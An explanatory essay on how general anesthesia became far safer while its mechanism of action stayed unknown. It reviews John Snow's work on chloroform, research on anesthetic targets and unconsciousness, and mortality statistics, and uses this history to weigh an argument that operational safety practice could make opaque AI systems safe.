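# How General Anesthesia Became Safer Without a Known Mechanism, and What That Suggests for AI

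## What is general anesthesia, and why compare it with AI?

General anesthesia is a reversible, drug-induced state in which patients are unconscious, do not move and form no memories, and usually need support for their breathing and circulation. Its public history began in October 1846, when William Morton, a Boston dentist, gave ether to a surgical patient at the Massachusetts General Hospital. Anesthesia is now routine. *Genetic Assessment of Neurotoxicity Accompanied by Inhalational Anesthesia in Preclinical Studies* gives a figure of about 230 million anesthetic procedures worldwide each year, which appears to include regional and local anesthesia and sedation.

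By most accounts, anesthesia became far less deadly during the twentieth century, while nobody could fully explain how the drugs cause unconsciousness. This history has attracted interest from outside medicine because engineers now build artificial intelligence systems whose workings they cannot explain either. If careful practice made anesthesia safer without that explanation, it might do the same for AI. Testing this idea requires knowing what an anesthetist does and what can go wrong.

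### From induction to waking

General anesthesia begins with induction, the passage from waking to unconsciousness. The anesthetist usually injects a drug into a vein or has the patient breathe an anesthetic gas. *Change in auditory evoked potential index and bispectral index during induction* describes a typical sequence in 45 patients. They first breathed oxygen through a face mask while the anesthetists injected midazolam, thiopental or ketamine. The anesthetists inferred from a patient's behavior that he or she was unconscious, once the patient no longer answered spoken commands or blinked when the eyelashes were touched (the eyelash reflex). They then gave a continuous infusion of propofol to maintain unconsciousness, an opioid for pain, and the muscle relaxant rocuronium to make it easier to pass a breathing tube into the windpipe.

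At ordinary doses, the same drugs suppress several functions that normally keep a person alive. An anesthetized patient doesn't cough when saliva goes down the wrong way, as a sleeping person would, so stomach contents can run into the lungs. The slack tissues of the throat can also block the airway. Most anesthetics weaken the drive to breathe, and a patient under a full dose of muscle relaxant cannot breathe at all, so a machine or a person squeezing a bag has to do it for them. Blood pressure tends to fall because many of the drugs widen the blood vessels or weaken the heartbeat.

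The anesthetist therefore has to adjust the dose to the patient and the stage of the operation while keeping oxygen and blood reaching the brain. In *Let No Patient be Harmed by Anesthesia*, Gravenstein (1999), a professor of anesthesiology and a founding member of the executive committee of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, divided operating room monitors into those used for safety and those used to adjust the dose. He found that anesthetists measure much more for safety than for dosing. His examples of error are mundane, such as attaching the wrong gas cylinder, setting a mixture with too little oxygen, or failing to notice that a hose has come off the ventilator. Preventing these errors doesn't require knowing how the drug produces unconsciousness.

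Waking from anesthesia is also dangerous. *Evolution of Electroencephalogram Signal Analysis Techniques during Anesthesia* describes the four stages that the American anesthetist Arthur Guedel distinguished. While waking, the patient passes through one in which breathing is irregular, the vocal cords are most likely to clamp shut, and the patient cannot yet protect the airway. A patient in this stage can look ready to have the breathing tube removed before it is safe, so the rule is to wait until the patient responds to commands. The fourth stage is overdose. The drug suppresses the brainstem centers that control breathing and blood pressure, so breathing stops and blood pressure keeps falling until the circulation collapses.

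### The death of Hannah Greener

Doctors in the 1840s had anesthetic drugs but almost no equipment. James Young Simpson of Edinburgh introduced chloroform in late 1847, and within months it had replaced ether across most of Europe. John Snow, now known mostly for his work on cholera, was a London physician who specialized in anesthesia. In *On narcotism by the inhalation of vapours*, he complained in 1848 that chloroform had come into general use with no previous teaching on the subject in the medical schools.

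On 28 January 1848, Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old who lived near Newcastle, was to have a toenail removed. The doctor, Meggison, put about a teaspoonful of chloroform on a cloth and held it over her mouth and nose. After half a minute her arm was rigid and she seemed unconscious, so the surgeon began to cut. She kicked, her lips went white, and she sputtered. She was dead within two minutes of her first breath of the vapor. Meggison threw cold water in her face, gave her brandy, and opened a vein in her arm and then the jugular, from which no blood flowed.

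He had looked at her pupils, pinched her cheek, and watched her breathing and pulse, and he could have checked little else. He had no monitor except perhaps a finger on the pulse, little knowledge of the drug's pharmacology, and no effective means of resuscitation, as Gravenstein remarked. He also didn't know how much chloroform she was breathing.

Snow thought that last quantity decisive in *On the fatal cases of inhalation of chloroform*, a paper he read to a London medical society in March 1849. He estimated that the air reaching Greener's lungs held 10 or 15 percent chloroform vapor when it should have held about 5. He calculated that an adult needs to inhale about 36 minims of chloroform for surgery (a minim is roughly 0.06 milliliters) and absorbs about half, so some 18 minims are in the blood when the surgeon starts. A little more than 30 minims in the blood would stop the breathing,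 and 36 or 37 would stop the heart, so a fatal dose was only about twice a useful one. He also reasoned that the lungs act as a reservoir. If the vapor is strong, they may still hold enough when the doctor takes the cloth away for another 12 minims to pass into the blood. That would bring the total to 30, so a patient could die after the doctor had stopped giving chloroform.

Snow called these figures approximations, and they came largely from experiments on small animals in glass jars. He demonstrated the principle to his audience with two linnets. He evaporated twelve grains of chloroform in a jar of 100 cubic inches and put the first bird inside. It died within half a minute, although the jar held enough air to keep it comfortable for ten minutes or more. With the same twelve grains in a jar six times as large, the second bird grew unsteady, lost consciousness after about two minutes,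 and recovered soon after he took it out. The remedy was to dilute the vapor and give it slowly. Snow had recommended this early in January 1848, a few weeks before Greener died, advising that it should take at least about two minutes to bring on insensibility.

Experts disagreed about what had killed her. Sir John Fife, who examined the body, blamed congestion of the lungs. Simpson thought she had choked on the brandy. Snow, in *The fatal chloroform case at Newcastle*, a letter to the *Lancet* that February, argued that the state of her heart and lungs pointed to a kind of asphyxia. A year later he spoke of an overdose acting on the brain and nerves, and said the evidence could not settle whether her heart had kept beating after she stopped breathing. His practical advice stayed the same even as his explanation changed. As late as 2002, the journal *Anesthesiology* published an article on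 the case titled *An unexplained death*.

The advice was only part of the answer. Snow held that chloroform was "perfectly safe when carefully regulated", and in *On the Administration of Chloroform* (1851) he listed the known deaths as support. Of the first eleven, eight involved a handkerchief or napkin, and in the two that involved an inhaler, the person giving the chloroform had no medical training. This is suggestive, but Snow did not know how many patients each method had been used on, so the list is weak evidence of how risky each one was. His theory also failed to account for one way chloroform could kill. According to Pierce (1986), in *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology*, the dispute over chloroform went on for some sixty years, until researchers showed that light chloroform, together with the body's own adrenaline, can cause ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers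 and pumps no blood. The death of the frightened girl who kicked at the first cut fits that description rather well, though nobody can now confirm it.

The comparison with AI concerns an anesthetic's mechanism of action, meaning the chain of causes from the drug's binding in the body to the loss of consciousness. Snow was working on a different question, how chloroform kills and at what dose. A doctor can know a good deal about that while knowing almost nothing about the mechanism.

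### Counting the deaths

Two of Snow's other cases show why statistics on anesthetic deaths need careful definitions. A patient of a Mr. Robinson died suddenly in the chair, a moment after complaining that the vapor was too weak. Most people blamed the chloroform, but Snow blamed fright acting on a diseased heart. Another patient died in Paris during an amputation at the hip, and Snow thought an overdose and the injury from the unfinished operation had both contributed.

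Both are perioperative deaths, meaning deaths from any cause during surgery or within a stated period after it. Anesthesia-related mortality includes only deaths that reviewers attribute at least partly to the anesthetic, as distinct from the surgery or the patient's disease. The Paris death would count as anesthesia-related, but whether the death of Robinson's patient would count depends on the reviewer. Every such figure therefore relies on judgment. Pierce wanted anesthetists to prevent many more accidents than they did, but still warned that an unknown number of deaths under anesthesia result from disease or individual sensitivity rather than mistakes.

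Comparisons over time also have to account for how ill the patients were, usually by using the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) physical status scale. Grade I means a normal healthy patient, and grade II means a patient with mild systemic disease, which includes current smokers and people with well-controlled diabetes. Higher grades mean more serious illness. The anesthesiologist assigns the final grade on the day of anesthesia, and two anesthesiologists do not always agree. When a grade I or II patient dies, the anesthetic or the surgery is more likely to be the cause than when the patient was already gravely ill.

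The accident literature also refers often to hypoxia and esophageal intubation. Hypoxia means that too little oxygen reaches the tissues, which can damage the brain within minutes. One cause is esophageal intubation, in which the anesthetist places the breathing tube in the gullet instead of the windpipe, so the ventilator pumps oxygen into the stomach instead of the lungs. The two openings lie next to each other at the back of the throat. Pierce listed this mistake among the common complications in malpractice claims.

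### The argument from anesthesia to AI

The AI model behind a modern chatbot is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations that depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the network's layout and the data, and a training procedure then changes the weights in tiny steps, each of which brings the model's output slightly closer to what the training rewards. No one writes down the rules the finished model follows. Engineers can inspect every weight and record every intermediate result, but a single weight means nothing alone and contributes to a vast range of unrelated outputs. A full record of the arithmetic therefore does not explain why the model gave a particular answer. A system is opaque in this sense when its builders know its design and training but cannot explain in detail why it produces a given output. Interpretability is the study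 of how a model's internal computations produce its behavior.

Writers who reason from medicine to AI do not always spell out their steps. Put explicitly, the argument from anesthesia is this:

1. While anesthesia was becoming safer, nobody knew the mechanism by which the drugs cause unconsciousness.
2. Deaths caused by anesthesia nevertheless fell greatly.
3. Operational practice caused the fall. This means monitoring, standards, checklists, safer equipment, training and the systematic study of accidents.
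4. Opaque AI systems are like anesthetics in the respects that allowed such practice to work.
5. Therefore similar practice could make opaque AI systems safe.

Judging whether the mechanism was unknown requires laboratory evidence from pharmacology and neuroscience about where anesthetic molecules bind and what happens in the brain afterwards. It also requires knowing when each discovery was made, since a discovery from the 1990s cannot have helped an anesthetist in 1960. The answer also depends on how much must be explained before a mechanism counts as known. *Etiology of Burst Suppression EEG Patterns* names the GABA-A receptor, a protein through which nerve cells inhibit one another, as the probable main target of general anesthetics, but a target is only part of a mechanism.

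Measuring the fall in deaths requires comparing attributed deaths per anesthetic given, in comparable patients, from periods decades apart. Gravenstein put the decline since the 1950s at tenfold or more, but two honest reviewers using the definitions above could easily arrive at different numbers.

A falling death rate does not show what made it fall. To attribute the fall to operational practice, researchers need trials of particular monitors or checklists, comparisons of hospitals before and after a new standard, and studies that identify what went wrong in accidents. They must also consider rival explanations, such as better drugs and better surgery. After listing many safety features, Gravenstein wrote that mortality had dropped "whether or not in response to these developments".

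We can test the comparison between AI and anesthetics by listing the features of anesthesia that helped doctors make it safer, then looking for each of them in AI. No single statistic, such as a death rate, measures how alike the two are. The features to look for are harm that appears quickly, a few measurable quantities that warn of it, enough time for someone to intervene, and behavior that stays the same from one day to the next. Evaluations of AI models and records of incidents involving them provide evidence on all four.

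The conclusion has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is only that ignorance of a mechanism does not by itself rule out safety, and a single well-documented historical case does much to support it. The strong reading is that practice of this kind would be enough for the AI systems that companies are building now or will build soon. This depends heavily on the fourth premise, and it also requires evidence that AI developers have, or could create, working counterparts to the anesthetist's monitors, standards and accident reports.

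## What is known about how anesthetics work?

The question of how anesthetics work can mean which molecules the drugs bind to, how that binding causes unconsciousness, or how the drugs can stop a patient's breathing and heart. The first two make up the mechanism of action, and the third is the mechanism of injury. Doctors understood the mechanism of injury well enough to act on it long before they had a good answer to either of the other questions.

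If a patient stops breathing after too much ether, the anesthetist can turn off the ether and squeeze air into the lungs. This works whether ether acts on fats, proteins or something else. By 1950 anesthetists knew the main ways these drugs kill, including overdose, which Snow studied, and the disturbed heart rhythm that chloroform can cause. Researchers first traced the weakened breathing to a particular receptor in the 2000s, through experiments on mice, but anesthetists had never needed to know the receptor to rescue a patient.

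### Fats or proteins?

Around 1900, Hans Horst Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton each found that the better an anesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it is needed to anesthetize an animal. This was the earliest clue to which molecules anesthetics act on. If one gas dissolves ten times as well as another, roughly a tenth of the concentration is enough, so about the same amount ends up in the oil. According to *Touch, light, wounding*, a 2024 review of anesthetics in plants, Meyer and Overton inferred that the drugs dissolve in the thin fatty membrane around nerve cells, make it more fluid, and disturb the cell once enough has built up. This would explain why such different chemicals have the same effect, since a drug that only has to dissolve in fat does not need a particular shape.

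The theory dominated for decades, but it could not explain some findings. Some anesthetics exist in two mirror-image forms that dissolve equally well in fat. According to *Are volatile anesthetics neuroprotective or neurotoxic?*, the two forms can differ in potency, and some compounds that closely resemble anesthetics in structure and solubility do not anesthetize. *Inhaled Anesthetics* notes that the differences between mirror-image forms are larger in laboratory preparations than in whole animals, which weakens that evidence. *Mechanisms of Anesthetic Action and Neurotoxicity* cites work by Harris and Groh in which a 1°C change in temperature affected the membrane about as much as general anesthetics do, yet a mild fever does not anesthetize anyone.

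The Meyer-Overton correlation is consistent with anesthetics acting on either fat or protein. *Centennial for the Meyer-Overton rule* (Ueda and Matsuki, 2000) points out that the correlation shows only that the site where anesthetics act has physical properties like those of olive oil. A pocket inside a protein can also have these properties.

In *Do general anaesthetics act by competitive binding to specific receptors?* (1984), Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb tested whether anesthetics can act directly on a protein with no fat around it. They used luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow by acting on a smaller molecule called luciferin. For each anesthetic, they compared the concentration that halved the enzyme's activity with the concentration that anesthetizes animals. The two concentrations were almost identical over a 100,000-fold range of potency, for inhaled drugs such as halothane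 and chloroform as well as for alcohols, ketones, ethers and alkanes. The anesthetics inhibited the enzyme by competing with luciferin for a site that had room for one large anesthetic molecule or more than one small one.

Humans have no luciferase, so the experiment could not show where anesthetics act in the brain. It did show that a protein alone can reproduce the olive-oil pattern, which removed the best reason for thinking that anesthetics act on fat. By 1994, when they published *Molecular and cellular mechanisms of general anaesthesia*, Franks and Lieb were confident that anesthetics act directly on proteins, and perhaps on only a few of them. The lipid theory still has some defenders. But according to a PsyPost article on later experiments by Karl Herold and colleagues at Weill Cornell, studies that found isoflurane altering membranes had used concentrations no patient would receive.

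### The altered mice

The GABA-A receptor is the protein with the strongest evidence for being a target of general anesthetics. It consists of five subunits around a pore. When the signaling chemical GABA binds to it, the pore opens and chloride ions flow into the nerve cell, making the cell less likely to fire. *What's New in Intravenous Anaesthesia?* identifies the receptor as the main target of propofol, etomidate and the barbiturates, all of which strengthen this inhibition.

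A drug can bind to a receptor without that binding causing anesthesia. Anesthetics interact with many receptors, and Garcia, Kolesky and Jenkins (2010), in *General Anesthetic Actions on GABAA Receptors*, hold that only a handful of these interactions matter. Researchers can find out which ones matter by changing a receptor and seeing whether the drug still works.

Rachel Jurd and colleagues did this in 2003 using mice with a single altered amino acid in the receptor's beta-3 subunit, methionine instead of asparagine at position 265. Laboratory work had already shown that this position is crucial to how etomidate and propofol act on the receptor. Researchers give such mice and ordinary mice the same drug and compare their reflexes. A conscious mouse laid on its back turns over, so researchers use the loss of this righting reflex as a stand-in for loss of consciousness. A mouse also normally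 pulls its hind leg away from a painful pinch, and the loss of that reflex is the test of immobility.

*Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABAA receptors* reports that etomidate and propofol did not immobilize mice with an altered beta-3 subunit or depress their breathing, and had a weaker hypnotic effect on them, but low doses of etomidate still made them sluggish. Low doses of etomidate did not sedate mice with an altered beta-2 subunit, but the drug could still make them unconscious and immobile. This is strong evidence, at least in mice, that these drugs cause their effects by acting on GABAA receptors. It also shows that "anesthesia" is several effects, which a drug can produce through different versions of one receptor.

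The evidence is less clear for inhaled drugs. Liao, Sonner and colleagues found in *β3-containing gamma-aminobutyric acidA receptors are not major targets* that mice with the same beta-3 mutation need only 16 percent more enflurane and 21 percent more halothane before they stop pulling the leg away. These small increases may not reflect the receptor's full importance, because isoflurane still acts on the mutated receptor to some extent, according to *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated*.

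Inhaled anesthetics probably have several other targets. *Molecular and Integrative Physiological Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia* lists two-pore potassium channels among them. When these open, potassium leaks out of the nerve cell, which makes the cell harder to excite. Ketamine works mostly by blocking the NMDA receptor, through which nerve cells excite one another. *How do general anaesthetics work?* suggests that each drug has its own combination of molecular actions, which may be why no known compound specifically reverses general anesthesia.

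Even when an anesthetic's target is well established, we can predict little about the drug's effect on the brain. Xenon and ketamine both block NMDA receptors, but *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a review from August 2026, describes how xenon slows the electrical rhythms recorded from the scalp (the electroencephalogram, or EEG) while ketamine produces fast activity.

### From receptors to unconsciousness

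Researchers trying to explain how anesthetics cause unconsciousness have difficulty measuring it. They usually infer it from a lack of response, but an unresponsive person may still be conscious. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026) describes volunteers who stopped responding under ketamine but later reported vivid experiences. Volunteers who became equally unresponsive under propofol or xenon reported no such experiences. A good theory therefore has to explain the loss of consciousness as well as the loss of responsiveness.

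One family of theories concerns the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes sensory signals to the cortex and constantly exchanges signals with it. *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* (Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reports recordings from macaques kept unconscious with propofol. Slow waves swept the cortex about once per second, and nerve cells fired in bursts separated by near silence. Electrical stimulation of the central thalamus restored signs of wakefulness while the animals were still receiving the drug. In another primate experiment that Kordas reviews, stimulating the ventrolateral thalamus had no comparable effect, so electricity alone does not explain the arousal. These experiments show that the central thalamus can wake the cortex, but not that propofol works by shutting it down, since stimulation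 might overcome a problem that began somewhere else.

Another account attributes unconsciousness to disrupted communication within the cortex, especially feedback from the front of the brain to the parietal areas behind it. In 18 surgical patients that Kordas discusses, this feedback was stronger than signaling in the opposite direction during wakefulness, weakened under propofol or sevoflurane, and returned as the patients recovered. A team led by George Mashour found a similar loss under ketamine. The Scientist's *A common path to unconsciousness* called this the strongest evidence yet for a mechanism common to all anesthetics. But if some people under ketamine are having vivid experiences, the loss of feedback it shares with propofol may explain why patients lose contact with their surroundings without explaining why they lose consciousness.

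Experiments on single pathways somewhat favor the cortical account. In mouse brain tissue, isoflurane weakened feedback between cortical areas more than it weakened signals from the thalamus. Anesthesia may also keep feedback from having an effect once it reaches a cell. Large nerve cells in layer 5 of the cortex receive feedback on their uppermost branches and sensory input lower down. In awake mice, exciting the upper branches makes the cell body fire strongly, but under anesthesia this effect disappears. This coupling between the upper branches and the cell body also requires signals from the higher thalamus, so the thalamic, cortical and cellular theories could be describing parts of the same failure.

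The slow waves are probably not the whole explanation. Kordas cites an experiment in which researchers used a designer drug to replace the waves with steady firing in one hemisphere of an anesthetized animal. The animal remained unresponsive, possibly because both hemispheres have to recover.

### Does anesthesia destabilize the brain?

A newer proposal concerns how quickly brain activity settles after a disturbance. *Propofol anesthesia destabilizes neural dynamics across cortex* (Eisen, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2024) analyzed recordings from about 250 electrodes in four areas of cortex as two macaques lost and regained consciousness with propofol.

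In the simplest model, if a sound pushes brain activity a distance *x₀* from its resting level, the distance remaining after time *t* is *x₀e^(−λt)*. The larger λ is, the faster the activity settles. As λ approaches zero the disturbance lasts longer, and below zero it grows. "Less stable" here means that λ is closer to zero, so the brain still recovers, but more slowly. The team fitted a more elaborate model, with many such rates, to 15-second stretches of data and examined the slowest tenth. Every area in both animals became less stable under propofol, and the overall measure of instability nearly doubled. The effect also appeared in the raw responses when the researchers played a tone and then blew a puff of air at the animal. Activity settled before the puff when the animals were awake, but not when they were under propofol.

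It is at least possible for a drug that strengthens inhibition to make the brain less stable, odd as that seems. Eisen and colleagues found that adding inhibition destabilized simulated networks with random connections.

In March 2026 the same group extended the finding to ketamine and dexmedetomidine, a sedative that reduces the release of norepinephrine. In *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain*, Trafton quotes the neuroscientist Earl Miller as saying that the three drugs "appear to do the exact same thing." The abstract of the study, *Similar destabilization of neural dynamics under different general anesthetics*, makes the more careful claim that destabilization may be a shared neural correlate of unconsciousness, which means it could accompany unconsciousness without causing it. In 2025 Miller's laboratory had already found that ketamine and dexmedetomidine both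 shift the timing of brain waves between regions (MIT, *Different anesthetics, same result*). The two effects cannot both be the single cause of unconsciousness. Monkeys also cannot report whether they were dreaming, and in the propofol study the researchers treated the closing of the eyes as the moment consciousness was lost.

The human evidence conflicts directly on whether propofol makes brain activity more or less stable. In *Dynamical criticality during induction of anesthesia in human ECoG recordings* (2014), Alonso, Proekt and colleagues used electrodes on the surface of patients' brains and concluded that propofol makes activity more stable. Eisen and colleagues tried the same type of model on their monkey data and found that it predicted the next moment worse than guessing that nothing would change. That is a serious objection to the older method, but it does not establish what happens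 in people. In *Propofol anesthesia induces a brain state of intermediate consciousness* (June 2026), Dissouky, Bröhl and colleagues still described propofol's effect on the stability of human brain networks as unclear.

The hypothesis that anesthetics work by disturbing microtubules is more speculative. Microtubules are protein tubes that support a cell and help carry materials around it. A theory called orchestrated objective reduction holds that consciousness depends on quantum effects inside them. If anesthetics work by disturbing the tubes, a drug that stabilizes them should make animals harder to anesthetize. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), Khan, Huang and colleagues tested this by giving male rats such a drug and then 4 percent isoflurane. The rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the righting reflex than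 they had before receiving the drug, according to *Conscious active inference II*, a later paper from the same laboratory.

This suggests that microtubules have some influence on anesthesia. But the experiment measured how long the rats took to go under, not the dose they needed, and an animal that breathes in less gas also takes longer. Stabilizing microtubules might also alter nerve cells in ways that don't involve quantum effects. If the quantum theory is right, more potent anesthetics should damp quantum effects in microtubules more strongly, but so far only computer modeling has shown this, according to *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review from April 2026.

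### Dosing a drug without a theory

Anesthetists can nevertheless dose an inhaled drug precisely. The standard unit is the minimum alveolar concentration, or MAC, which Edmond Eger and colleagues defined in 1965. One MAC is the concentration in the lungs, at normal atmospheric pressure, at which half of patients do not move when the surgeon cuts. John Severinghaus recalls that Eger had noticed how well the concentration at the end of a breath indicates the depth of anesthesia (*In conversation with…John Wendell Severinghaus*). Severinghaus suggested the name, thinking of the Mach number for aircraft speed.

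The last air in an exhaled breath comes from deep in the lungs. After some minutes at a steady setting, the anesthetic gas in the lungs comes close to equilibrium with the gas in the blood and brain. Anesthesiologists can therefore measure this air with a sensor near the mouth to estimate how much of the drug the brain is getting, without needing to know what the drug does there.

*Pulse pressure variation and stroke volume variation under different inhaled concentrations* describes how to find the MAC of an individual pig. The researchers started isoflurane at 2 percent, waited 15 minutes, and clamped a toe for a minute. If the pig moved, they raised the concentration by a tenth of its current value. If it lay still, they lowered it by a tenth, waited, and tried again. If a pig lies still at 2 and 1.8 percent but moves at 1.62 percent, its MAC is between the last two values, or about 1.7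 percent.

A surgeon makes the first cut in a patient only once, so human studies combine patients who received different concentrations. The results follow a steep S-shaped curve. A common way to write it is:

share who lie still = *cⁿ* / (*cⁿ* + MAC*ⁿ*)

Here *c* is the concentration and *n* sets the steepness. The usual rule of thumb is that 1.3 MAC keeps about 95 percent of patients still, which requires an *n* of about 11. For a gas with a MAC of 2 percent, this gives:

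| Concentration | Multiple of MAC | Patients who lie still |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 0.8 | 8% |
| 1.8% | 0.9 | 23% |
| 2.0% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 2.2% | 1.1 | 74% |
| 2.6% | 1.3 | 95% |

So a modest increase in dose raises the anesthetist's chance of success from about half to fairly high. The adjustments for individual patients are just as empirical. *Evolution of Electroencephalogram Signal Analysis Techniques during Anesthesia* reports that patients need more anesthetic if they have a fever or an overactive thyroid, and less if they are old, pregnant or cold. Chronic alcoholism also raises the requirement, but *Ethanol reduces the minimum alveolar concentration of sevoflurane in rats* found that alcohol already in the blood lowers it, at least in rats. Doctors often cannot tell whether a patient is a chronic drinker or has just been drinking, and they have no definitive guidelines for adjusting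 the dose.

The method is reliable for movement, the outcome researchers measured. Separate values exist for responding to speech and for the surge of adrenaline at the first cut, because these stop at different concentrations. No MAC value directly measures experience, which is one reason awareness during surgery remains possible.

### What was unknown in 1950, 1985 and 2026

The first premise of the argument from anesthesia is that nobody knew the mechanism while anesthesia was becoming safer. This premise holds up well, though the gaps in knowledge changed over time.

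In 1950 nobody had identified a molecule in the brain through which anesthetics work. Researchers did not know whether the drugs acted on fat or protein, and they had no tested explanation of how acting on either could cause unconsciousness.

In 1985 researchers knew that anesthetics that dissolve more readily in olive oil tend to be more potent, and that a protein could account for this pattern. Laboratory work had also linked barbiturates to GABA receptors and ketamine to NMDA receptors. Researchers did not know which of these actions caused anesthesia in a living animal, or how any of them led to unconsciousness.

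As of October 2026, researchers know that etomidate and propofol produce much of their effect through GABA-A receptors, and that NMDA receptors are central to ketamine's effect. They do not know how much each target contributes to the effect of the inhaled gases, which change in brain activity is sufficient for unconsciousness, or whether that change is the same for every drug. They also have no measurement that can confirm an unresponsive patient is experiencing nothing.

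## How far have deaths from anesthesia fallen?

The second premise of the argument from anesthesia is that deaths caused by anesthesia fell greatly. In rich countries they probably fell about tenfold between the 1950s and the 2000s. Some better-known figures imply a fall of more than a hundredfold, but they compare different kinds of patients and different kinds of death. There is little evidence of any fall in poorer countries.

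Early researchers had trouble counting both the anesthetics given and the deaths they caused. *The Risks of Anesthesia*, a note from 1896, mentions 61 deaths under anesthesia in the United Kingdom in a year, 52 of them from chloroform, but like Snow's list, it doesn't give the number of patients who received each drug. *The Relative Dangers of Anæsthesia by Chloroform and Ether* covers 209,893 cases that a physician collected by visiting hospitals around the world. If a hospital had no reliable records, he asked the house surgeons how many anesthetics they gave in an average week and multiplied to estimate the total. He usually let the hospital's officers decide which deaths the anesthetic had caused. If they offered no opinion, he counted only immediate deaths.

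A German survey shows how much such rules can matter. It recorded 20 deaths in 51,846 administrations, or about 390 per million, according to the *Report of the Collective Investigation Committee on Anæsthesia* (1895). That is lower than the rate American researchers found in university hospitals in the 1950s. The German surgeons probably counted fewer of the deaths, and they may have operated on healthier patients. They mostly used chloroform and seem unlikely to have been safer than Americans sixty years later.

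### One death in 1,560

Modern comparisons usually start with Beecher and Todd's *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery* (1954), which examined 599,548 anesthetics given at ten American university hospitals from 1948 to 1952. About 1 in 75 patients died, 7,977 in all, and Beecher and Todd assigned a primary cause to each death. They blamed the patient's own disease for the deaths of 1 in 95 patients and anesthesia for the deaths of 1 in 1,560. The anesthesia rate works out at roughly 384 deaths, or 641 per million anesthetics. They estimated that anesthesia killed 2.4 times as many people as polio in 1952, and argued that it should count as a major public health problem.

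Later writers disagree about what the 1 in 1,560 figure includes. Boehm (2018) lists it as the rate of deaths caused directly by anesthesia in a German review, *Morbidität und Letalität in der Anästhesiologie*. Others use it for anesthesia-related deaths in general, and Gravenstein gives the study's overall figure as about 1 in 2,000.

Another count from the same decade was lower. Phillips, Frazier and colleagues (1960), in *The Baltimore Anesthesia Study Committee*, reviewed 1,024 postoperative deaths in Baltimore hospitals between 1953 and 1959. They judged anesthesia the principal cause in 6.3 percent and a contributing factor in 12.9 percent, and reported 4 anesthesia-associated deaths per 10,000 operations, or 400 per million. If that rate covers both groups, anesthesia was the principal cause of only about 130 deaths per million operations. The apparent size of the fall can therefore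 differ several-fold depending on which 1950s figure is used as the baseline.

### One death in 200,000

The most famous modern figure comes from *To Err Is Human*, the US Institute of Medicine's report on medical error. As *Patient Safety*, an article addressed to anesthesiologists, quotes it, anesthesia mortality had fallen from 2 deaths per 10,000 anesthetics to 1 per 200,000 to 300,000. One in 200,000 is 5 per million. Dividing the 1950s rate by this one gives

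641 / 5 ≈ 128,

which would be a fall of two orders of magnitude.

Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, tried to trace the low figure because the Institute's reference did not identify the underlying studies. His literature search found only one study with a rate that low, a count of accidents at Harvard's hospitals. That study covered only patients of ASA grade I or II, and only deaths that happened during the operation and were caused solely by anesthesia.

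Beecher and Todd's rate of 641 per million includes both sick and healthy patients, and counts deaths at any point in their surgical care. Each of the Harvard restrictions lowers the rate, so part of the 128-fold difference would appear even if anesthetists had not improved. The lower figure may well be right for the patients it covers. *Improving patient safety in anesthesia* (2008) reports mortality as low as 1 in 250,000, but only for healthy patients.

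An estimate of 5 deaths per million is too low for surgical patients in general. *Anaesthesia Impacts Perioperative Risk and Outcomes* cites a British national audit that estimated 5.4 deaths per million general anesthetics from airway complications alone. Because hospitals underreport such deaths, the true figure may have been four times higher.

### A comparison using the same definition

A better method is to use the same definition of an anesthetic death at the start and end of the period. In *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (2012), Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues pooled 87 studies covering more than 21.4 million anesthetics. Every study had at least 3,000 patients and a mixture of ages and operations. They separated deaths due only to anesthesia from deaths to which it contributed and from deaths of any cause. They also grouped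 countries by the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Below, "richer" countries are those with a score of 0.8 or more.

| Deaths per million anesthetics | Before the 1970s | 1970s–80s | 1990s–2000s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anesthesia the only cause** | 357 | 52 | 34 | 10.5-fold fall |
| Richer countries | 357 | 32 | 25 | 14-fold fall |
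| Poorer countries | no data | 101 | 141 | no fall |
| **Anesthesia a contributing cause** | 650 | 323 | 143 | 4.5-fold fall |
| Richer countries | 684 | 234 | 85 | 8-fold fall |
| Poorer countries | 326 | 432 | 467 | 1.4-fold rise |
| **Any cause** | 10,603 | 4,533 | 1,176 | 9-fold fall |
| Richer countries | 10,467 | 1,982 | 1,095 | 10-fold fall |
| Poorer countries | 11,387 | 7,336 | 2,445 | 5-fold fall |

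The main result is the fall from 357 to 34. Both numbers describe deaths due only to anesthesia among mixed groups of patients, which is why the ratio is so much smaller than 128. When the team fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the odds of death, the slope was −0.053 per year. Since *e*^(−0.053) is about 0.95, the risk fell by about 5 percent a year and halved roughly every 13 years. The actual decline was less steady, with the rate falling nearly sevenfold between the first two periods and only by about a third after that. Bainbridge and colleagues point out that the improvement began before the patient-safety campaigns of the 1980s, which matters for deciding what caused it.

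These are crude rates: the team did not adjust them for the type of operation or for most differences between patients. Patients' average ASA grade worsened over the decades, so the true improvement may be larger. All-cause mortality was 557 per million for grade I patients and 61,797 per million for grade IV patients, whose disease constantly threatens their lives. At these rates, an imaginary hospital with 95 percent of its patients in grade I and the rest in grade IV would have about 3,600 deaths per million patients. If the grade IV share rose to 10 percent, it would have about 6,700, even with the same quality of care.

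Other weaknesses could bias the result in either direction. The researchers could not obtain some studies from the 1940s and 1950s. The studies they obtained varied more than chance would explain, used different time limits for counting deaths, and relied on reviewers' judgments about which deaths to blame on anesthesia. The confidence interval around the latest rate, 29 to 39 per million, reflects only the number of deaths and anesthetics, not the possibility that reviewers in 1955 and 2005 would have judged the same death differently.

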